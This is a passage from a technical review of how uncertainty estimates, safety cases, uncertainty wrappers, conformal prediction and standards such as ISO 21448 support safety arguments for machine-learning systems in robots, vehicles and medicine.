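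These gains may be smaller on a real robot. The remedy for sensor noise drew new readings from the simulator's exact state, which a physical arm doesn't have. Averaging readings also lowered success when the sensors were working properly, from 72.4% to 64.8% with the heavy cube. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to side effects of the resampling. Averaging accurate readings would normally do little harm, so an effect specific to this simulation may have lowered the combined trigger's success rate.

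The experiment's labels also differ from those in this report. Sensor faults that were absent from training are a shift in the inputs, and a heavier cube changes the result of the same movement. The experiment therefore separated two kinds of distribution shift. It supports matching the remedy to the fault, but provides little evidence on whether an ensemble's entropy split could identify the fault.

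Thresholds set from recorded data can also fail in operation. The researchers' first threshold was exceeded on more than 98% of time steps in normal operation, because prediction errors were five to ten times larger when the controller was running. They had to reset it using a short run under normal conditions.

### Stopping a robot that is still learning

A robot that learns by trial and error can damage things while learning. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, trained a network to evaluate each proposed action before the robot carries it out. The network outputs the predicted risk of a future safety violation and the epistemic uncertainty of that prediction. If either is above its threshold, a separately trained recovery policy takes over and moves the robot away from danger.

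Separating risk from uncertainty is different from separating noise from epistemic uncertainty, and a high value of either risk or uncertainty triggers the same action, recovery. The uncertainty estimate is needed because a low predicted risk is unreliable for actions that the training data hardly cover. For a task in which a real robot arm plugs in a USB connector, the thresholds were 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty, so an action with a predicted risk of only 0.2 would still trigger recovery if its uncertainty reached 0.45.

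Across this task and two simulated ones, using both estimates led to 23.5% fewer unsafe events than using risk alone and 31.1% fewer than using uncertainty alone. For the USB task, unsafe events per three-hour session fell from an average of 32 with risk alone to 15 with both, and the final success rate rose from 66% to 83%. There were only three sessions per method. The improvement was smallest for placing a nut on a peg, where unsafe events fell from 360 to 310.

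Using both estimates worked better than using either one alone. But Shithil and Liu did not test a single score that combines them, such as the predicted risk plus a multiple of its standard deviation. Since both estimates lead to the same recovery policy, a combined score might have worked as well.

### Correcting parts of a prediction

A person can sometimes correct part of a model's reasoning instead of taking over the whole case. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) describes text classifiers that first predict readable concepts, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and compute the final label from them. Several small networks predict each concept, and their disagreement gives the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. A separate output, trained on disagreement between human annotators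 where the data include it, estimates the noise.

Mukherjee and colleagues replaced some predicted concepts with their true values and measured the change in accuracy. Correcting the concepts with the highest noise estimates raised accuracy by 18.9 percentage points on average, compared with 4.3 points for those with the highest epistemic estimates. They suggest this is because annotators disagree most about concepts that strongly affect the label. Another possible explanation is that the true value of an ambiguous concept gives the classifier information that the text lacks.

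The evidence is thin. It comes from three runs, and the results include no single-score baseline, so they do not show that choosing actions by the split works better than choosing them by total uncertainty. One of the two data sets has no record of human disagreement, so it is doubtful that its "noise" estimate measures noise. For the other, the paper reports correcting the top five concepts, but the reviews have only four. Correcting all four would give the same result under either strategy, so the reported gap of 12 points is hard to interpret.

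Mukherjee and colleagues also sorted the reviews with a four-way rule like the one in the table above. The model was wrong on 14.3% of the reviews marked for a person because of high noise, and on 43.4% of those marked for more data because of high epistemic uncertainty. The rule therefore sent people the group with the lower error rate. The question-answering experiment in the previous section had the same problem. Collecting more data is a task for developers, and it doesn't help with the current case, which still needs an answer.

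### What clinicians want to see

The source of uncertainty may change what a reviewer should see, even if it does not change whether the case goes to a reviewer. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians who prescribe drugs. The survey described an AI agent that had passed a prescription to the clinician because its confidence was low. In one scenario, the evidence did not clearly favour any of several defensible drugs, and in the other, similar patients were rare in the training data. The survey did not use the words "aleatoric" or "epistemic".

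Of those who answered, 59.8% said that the two scenarios required fundamentally different approaches to the review. Another 9.8% saw minor differences, and 22.7% would approach both in the same way. Their preferences for the screen changed too:

| What the screen should show | Several defensible drugs | Patient rare in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options with relative confidence | 71.0% | 36.9% |
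| Patient data only, with no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

LaRocco and colleagues call the option with only patient data "abstention". They argue for it when the patient is unlike those in the training data, because people tend to follow a computer's recommendation even when it is wrong. Support for abstention tripled between the scenarios but did not reach a majority.

The survey measured stated preferences, mostly from one hospital system. It did not test whether different screens lead to better prescriptions. The scenarios also gave the reason the agent was uncertain, which a real agent would have to estimate. If the agent wrongly reported that several drugs were defensible, a clinician might rely on a list of options that the model had no basis for ranking.

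Clinicians agreed more strongly on plain abstention. About two thirds (67.4%) would not permit AI agents to prescribe unless a mechanism passes low-confidence cases to a clinician. Such a mechanism needs only one calibrated confidence score.

### Procedural variation at run time

None of these designs has a separate action for procedural variation. A vehicle on the road cannot retrain its network, and another sensor reading does not change the network's weights. An expert can decide the case, but would do the same if the uncertainty came from a small training set.

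The remedy for procedural variation is to average the predictions of several networks. A vehicle that already runs several networks to measure the variation can use their average whether the variation is large or small, without running any more networks, so there is little to decide at run time. Inoshita and Ueno's five networks ranged from 77.6% to 85.3% in accuracy, with a mean of 82.9%, and their averaged prediction was right 85.7% of the time.

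A vehicle could reduce computation by running one network on every image and the other four only when the first is unsure. If the first network were unsure on 10% of images, the vehicle would need an average of 1.4 network runs per image instead of 5. This method would not catch cases in which the first network was confidently wrong.

A second model of a different kind can help with errors that all five networks share. In a separate experiment on tracking pedestrians in video, Kumar and colleagues let a controller choose among five detectors of different sizes. It learned to switch to a larger detector when the epistemic signal rose, but not when only the noise signal did. The controller used 58.2% less computation than always running the largest detector, and detection quality stayed within 0.4%. A controller that used one combined score reduced computation by 44.6%, but Kumar and colleagues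 do not report its detection quality, so the first controller may have achieved some of its additional reduction by being less accurate.

If the networks still disagree after averaging and no better model is available, the vehicle has to slow down, stop or hand over control, whether the disagreement came from the seeds or from the data.

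## Using the parts in a safety argument

Before a vehicle goes on the road, its developer has to convince a regulator, a customer or an internal reviewer that the whole system is safe enough. The developer usually does this with a safety case, a structured argument that the system's remaining risk is acceptable. The developer starts from one main claim, such as "this pedestrian detector is safe enough for city streets", divides it into narrower claims, and supports each with evidence and stated assumptions.

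Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, write the main claim for a learned component as a probability. Let $A(i)$ mean that input $i$ meets the assumptions about operating conditions. Let $G(i,M(i))$ mean that the output of model $M$ meets its guarantee, for example by locating a hazardous object to within 20 centimetres. The component is acceptably safe if

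$$P\big(G(i,M(i))\mid A(i)\big)\ge AC,$$

where $AC$ is the required success rate and inputs occur as often as they do on the road. Nobody knows those frequencies exactly. A test gives the success rate only for the cases in the test set, so the developer also has to justify applying that rate to the road.

### Where each source enters

Burton and Herd divide the argument into claims about requirements, data, design, test performance and operation. Noise, approximation error and the other sources of uncertainty each fit naturally into this structure, although Burton and Herd do not organise the argument by source.

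| Source | Part of the argument | Evidence a developer could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Operating conditions and sensors | Limits on weather, speed and lighting; error rates with a dirty or blocked sensor |
| Approximation error, estimation bias | Choice of model | Comparison with a richer class; average residuals in each condition |
| Training-sample variation | Data coverage | Number of cases per condition; spread among models trained on separate subsets |
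| Procedural variation, optimisation error | Control of training | Stress tests on several seeds; results of longer training; a full record of the run |
| Distribution shift | Monitoring in operation | Tests of the monitor on shifted data; rules for restricting or stopping the system |

Burton and Herd make claims about the training procedure and the development tools, but none about random seeds. This omission matters most when the developer retrains the detector. Suppose the old and new detectors each miss 100 of 10,000 test pedestrians, but only 60 of those are the same people. The miss rate is unchanged, yet the new detector misses 40 people whom the old one found. If those 40 are mostly children, the new detector may be less safe.

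Burton and Herd require evidence that an update does not unacceptably worsen other safety properties. A developer can provide it by rerunning every safety test on the new weights and comparing the results case by case. A developer who keeps the data, settings, software versions and seed can recreate the old network if the new one fails. If the developer trains ten networks and deploys the one with the best test results, that network needs a fresh test, because it may have scored best by luck.

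### Doubts about the argument itself

Burton and Herd distinguish uncertainty in the environment, in observations of it, and in the technical system. Observation uncertainty covers imprecise sensor readings and incomplete data sets, so it mixes noise with training-sample variation. They add "assurance uncertainty", or doubt about whether the safety argument is complete and valid.

Doubt about a safety argument can be graded on four levels. Suppose a detector misses 10 of 1,000 test pedestrians. Level 1 is the randomness of the individual outcomes. Level 2 is statistical confidence in the 1% miss rate, which has a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. Level 3 is whether the evidence is complete, for example whether the 1,000 people include anyone in a wheelchair. Level 4 is whether the developer understands the problem well enough to know which characteristics matter. Variances and entropies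 describe the first two levels, so splitting a model's uncertainty precisely does little to resolve the other two.

Burton and Herd find a level 4 problem at the start of the argument for a pedestrian detector, because nobody can fully define what a pedestrian looks like. One of their remedies is to require the system to detect every obstacle, human or not. They also consider detectors of unfamiliar inputs hard to defend in a safety case, since developers cannot define "unfamiliar" precisely and such inputs are rare. More generally, when the evidence is weak, they advise restricting the conditions in which a system operates. This makes the system less useful but does not require an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

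### The uncertainty wrapper

The uncertainty wrapper, developed by researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, treats the network as a black box and gives an upper bound on the probability that the network's output is wrong in the current situation. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) describe the wrapper's three parts in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*. Model fit covers the model's limitations, input quality covers problems such as rain or a dirty lens, and scope compliance covers use outside the intended conditions.

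The developer builds the wrapper in these steps:

1. List factors that affect input quality, and find a way to measure each one during driving, such as a rain sensor.
2. Train a decision tree that uses these factors to predict whether the network's output is wrong. Each leaf of the tree is one type of situation, such as "dark, with heavy rain".
3. Run the network on separate calibration cases that represent the intended conditions, and count the errors in each leaf.
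4. Convert each count into an upper bound on the error rate at a chosen confidence level.
5. On the road, find the leaf for the current situation, and combine its bound with the estimated probability that the system is outside its scope.

The bound depends heavily on how many calibration cases a leaf contains. If a leaf has $n$ independent cases and no errors, the 99.9% bound $u$ solves $(1-u)^n=0.001$. With 200 cases, the bound is 3.4%. A bound of 0.72% requires about 956 cases without an error.

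Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested an uncertainty wrapper on images of German traffic signs in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*. They used 1,307 series of images, each taken as a car approached a sign, and added nine artificial defects, including haze, darkness and motion blur. Each leaf of the wrapper's decision tree had at least 200 calibration samples. The network misclassified 7.89% of single images. A majority vote over the images seen so far lowered this to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth image. The wrapper also used the history of the series, such as the share of earlier outputs that agreed with the vote. Its lowest upper bound on the probability of error was 0.72%, at 99.9% confidence, and it gave this bound in 65.9% of cases.

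They compared this with multiplying the error probabilities of successive images. If three images each have a 10% chance of error, multiplication gives a 0.1% chance that all three are wrong, but a dirty lens can cause the same mistake in every image. The multiplied estimates were highly overconfident.

The same dependence weakens the wrapper's bounds. The roughly 110,000 calibration images came from 392 original series, each with 28 artificially altered versions, so a leaf with 200 images may represent far fewer than 200 independent cases. The 99.9% confidence level also applies to each leaf separately, so with 50 leaves, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 5%. Groß and colleagues left out the scope part because all their test images were within the intended scope.

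Another weakness, noted by Gerber and colleagues, is that a pedestrian at 15.1 metres can fall into a different leaf from one at 14.9 metres and get a very different bound. Averaging many trees smooths these jumps but makes the estimate harder for an engineer to check.

### How the wrapper's parts compare with the sources

The wrapper's three parts differ from noise and epistemic uncertainty. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (2018) attributes the test error that model fit doesn't explain to data quality. Suppose a detector is wrong on 2% of clear images and 12% of rainy ones. The extra 10 percentage points would be attributed to data quality. But if the training set had few rainy images, adding more might remove 7 of those points, and those 7 would be epistemic.

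Model fit also combines several components, including approximation error, estimation bias, training-sample variation, the effects of the training run and any noise that remains in good conditions. Scope compliance is closest to distribution shift, but it covers only changes that the scope factors capture. For example, a location check can detect that a car has left Germany but not that its brakes are worn.

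A developer who only needs to limit the error rate does not need to separate the parts of the uncertainty, because the errors counted in calibration include those from every source. The bound for rainy images is valid whether the errors come from the rain or from the training set, as long as the calibration cases represent conditions on the road. The bound therefore fully accounts for bias, which disagreement between models cannot measure.

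For the scope part, Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* (2024) proposes comparing the distribution of incoming data with that of the training data. Part 2 (2024) converts the distance between the two distributions into an expected error rate, using a curve fitted to the errors on batches of 50 blurred or foggy images. For a traffic-sign network, the score was 0.00 to 0.11 on batches of traffic signs and 0.88 to 1.00 on photographs of house numbers.

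House numbers are an easy test because no sign classifier could classify them correctly. For a person detector, the scores were at most 0.15 on familiar data and about 0.44 on street scenes from another collection. Those scenes also contain people, and the detector may have found most of them. The higher score shows that the images differ, but it is a correct error estimate only if the detector was wrong about 44% of the time.

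### Evidence for each situation

An overall test result can hide a lack of evidence about a particular condition. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) tested a detector on 24,650 people in driving scenes, and it found 65% of them. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found 5 of 22. A flat prior gives an estimated detection rate of 25% in that condition, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 44%. Even this interval may be too narrow, because people in the same image are not independent cases.

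Herd and colleagues use foggy dawns as an example of conditions where performance appears adequate but needs more testing. Their figures support a stronger conclusion, since even 44% is far below the overall rate. They do suggest restricting use in such conditions until there is more evidence.

Such estimates also depend on identifying the situation correctly. If a faulty fog sensor assigned 1% of the 4,242 people seen on clear days to foggy dawns, the estimate for foggy dawns would double to about 51%. A developer therefore has to test both the detector and the sensors that assign cases to situations.

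### The SAFEXPLAIN project

The EU-funded SAFEXPLAIN project (October 2022 to September 2025) tried to fit deep learning into existing safety engineering. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, a progress report to March 2024, describes safety architectures in which a learned component supplies additional safety information, intervenes in the management of safety, or carries out the safety function itself. The component needs stronger evidence the more the system relies on it.

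The project also developed three checks on predictions. The first tests for inputs unlike the training data, such as a dog in front of a system trained on people. The second tests whether the model can give trustworthy predictions even for familiar inputs. The third tests for inputs with too little information, such as overlapping objects. These checks correspond closely to the domain, epistemic and aleatoric terms in the factorisation by Brando and colleagues. CORDIS's *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI* lists their work among the project's publications, along with a 2025 paper by Lowe, Ulan and colleagues on managing sources of uncertainty in developing and deploying safety-critical autonomous systems.

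Another part of the architecture runs different versions of a model side by side. According to Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Safexplain*, this makes it less likely that a single hardware fault or wrong prediction causes a failure. Averaging the versions' outputs can also reduce procedural variation, but versions trained on the same data can still make the same mistakes.

The partners applied the tools to road, rail and space systems. insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) describes a common demonstration for assisted braking in cars and for detecting anomalies in rail signalling or onboard diagnostics. The space company AIKO led the third case, on autonomous spacecraft operations (AIKO, *safexplain outcome*). In the rail case, the partner IKERLAN simulated inputs and outputs to avoid buying expensive equipment (AIODP, *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains*). Simulation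 can show that the checks trigger the right response, but it is weaker evidence about how often they would miss a real fault, because the simulator contains only the faults its developers thought of.

### What standards require

Road-vehicle standards instead divide hazards by cause. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults, such as a software bug or a broken component. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though everything works as designed, such as when a detector fails to detect a person in an unusual costume. Burton and Herd explain that ISO 21448 separates insufficiencies in the specification from insufficiencies in performance. Developers have to define acceptance criteria and look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that lead to hazardous behaviour. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this approach to AI in road vehicles.

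Aviation guidance comes closer to a split by source. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to consider the trade-off between bias and variance when they choose a model family, and to show that training is reproducible. Both are design-stage tasks. None of these four documents requires a deployed system to report noise and epistemic uncertainty separately, so a developer who uses the split in a safety case has to justify it.

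### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) names conformal prediction as the other method that works from outside the model and offers statistical guarantees. For a regression model, the developer computes the absolute errors on $n$ held-out cases and takes the $k$-th smallest, where $k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. The interval for a new case extends by that error on either side of the prediction. With 99 recorded stops and $\alpha=0.1$, the developer takes the 90th smallest error.

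The method assumes that the new case and the held-out cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks, so the interval $C(x)$ satisfies

$$P\big(y\in C(x)\big)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee holds for any model and any data distribution (*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, 2021). But the guaranteed probability is an average over all cases and all possible calibration sets. When calibration data are scarce, a single predictor's coverage can fall well below that average. With nine calibration cases and a 90% target, for example, about 13% of calibration sets give intervals that cover less than 80% of new cases. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez,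 Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee for a single calibrated predictor instead.

Average coverage can hide poor coverage in a dangerous condition. For example, the earlier straight-line model underestimates braking distance by 10 metres at 100 km/h. With plenty of calibration data, its 90% conformal interval extends about 7.8 metres on either side of the prediction. This interval contains 90% of all stops but only 14% of those at 100 km/h. The developer could calibrate separately for high speeds, but that requires enough recorded stops at those speeds.

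The interval's width does not identify the source of the error either. A model with the correct curve and a noise standard deviation of 4.8 metres would have the same 7.8-metre interval. A better model class would narrow the straight line's interval, but narrowing the correct model's interval would require better inputs. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes conformal predictors as primarily capturing aleatoric uncertainty, but the straight line's interval is wide mainly because of approximation error. Jiménez and colleagues are right to treat conformal prediction as a complement to the split, not a replacement. *Epistemic Deep Learning* also warns that coverage may fail under distribution shift, because the new cases are no longer exchangeable with the old ones.

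### Are epistemic estimates lower bounds?

Jiménez and colleagues offer three recommendations for safety-critical uses: treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty, assess bias separately, and use several complementary methods. For squared loss, simple algebra shows how far the lower-bound advice holds. If $k$ networks output $f_1,\dots,f_k$ with average $\bar f$, and the true mean is $m$, then

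$$\frac1k\sum_j(f_j-m)^2=(\bar f-m)^2+\frac1k\sum_j(f_j-\bar f)^2.$$

The last term, the disagreement, can't exceed the left-hand side, so it is a lower bound on the average squared error of the individual networks. But a car with an ensemble acts on $\bar f$, and the disagreement is not a lower bound on the squared error of $\bar f$. In the earlier distance example, the networks trained on set B output 14 and 16 metres when the true mean was 15, so their disagreement is 1 even though the error of their average is 0.

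Samples from an approximate posterior can also be much worse than the prediction the system uses, as with the Laplace approximation in the synthetic regression.

A safety case needs an upper limit on risk, so even a correct lower bound is of limited use. If the lower bound exceeds the permitted error, the developer should reject the model. If it doesn't, the developer has learned little, because the bias may be large.

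Checking bias separately is therefore more useful, because the developer can report the result on held-out data for each operating condition, with a confidence interval.

Using several methods to estimate uncertainty helps only if they fail in different ways. A deep ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout may miss the same bias, so their agreement is weak support for the prediction. The developer should decide in advance how to act when methods disagree, because choosing the most favourable estimate afterwards would make the argument misleading.

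### Very low failure rates

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) combines model, data and environmental uncertainty into a confidence score that the system updates during operation. Such a score can help a vehicle decide when to slow down, but it is much less useful as evidence that dangerous failures are extremely rare.

Suppose the target is at most one missed pedestrian per million encounters, and the detector alone misses 1 in 100. A monitor stops the car when the uncertainty score is high. To meet the target, the monitor must catch all but 1 in 10,000 of the detector's misses. It won't catch misses with low scores, and a low score is no evidence of how often the detector is wrong when the score is low.

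If a test finds no failures in $n$ independent cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. Showing that the monitor overlooks at most 1 in 10,000 of the detector's misses therefore requires about 30,000 misses, all of them caught. At one miss per 100 encounters, the developer needs three million encounters. Testing the detector and monitor together against the equivalent target, one failure per million encounters, also takes three million encounters without a failure. The score improves safety if it works, but it doesn't make a low failure rate easier to prove. The wrapper's lowest bound on traffic signs, 0.72%, corresponds to 7,200 errors per million.

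Simulation and deliberately difficult scenes can produce misses faster, provided those misses resemble the ones on the road. A second, different detector can also reduce the testing needed. If each detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. Supporting each 1-in-1,000 rate takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss. But if a tenth of the first detector's misses happen in thick fog that also blinds the second, the joint rate is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the target. The developer therefore has to test both detectors on the same difficult scenes and count how often both miss the same pedestrian.
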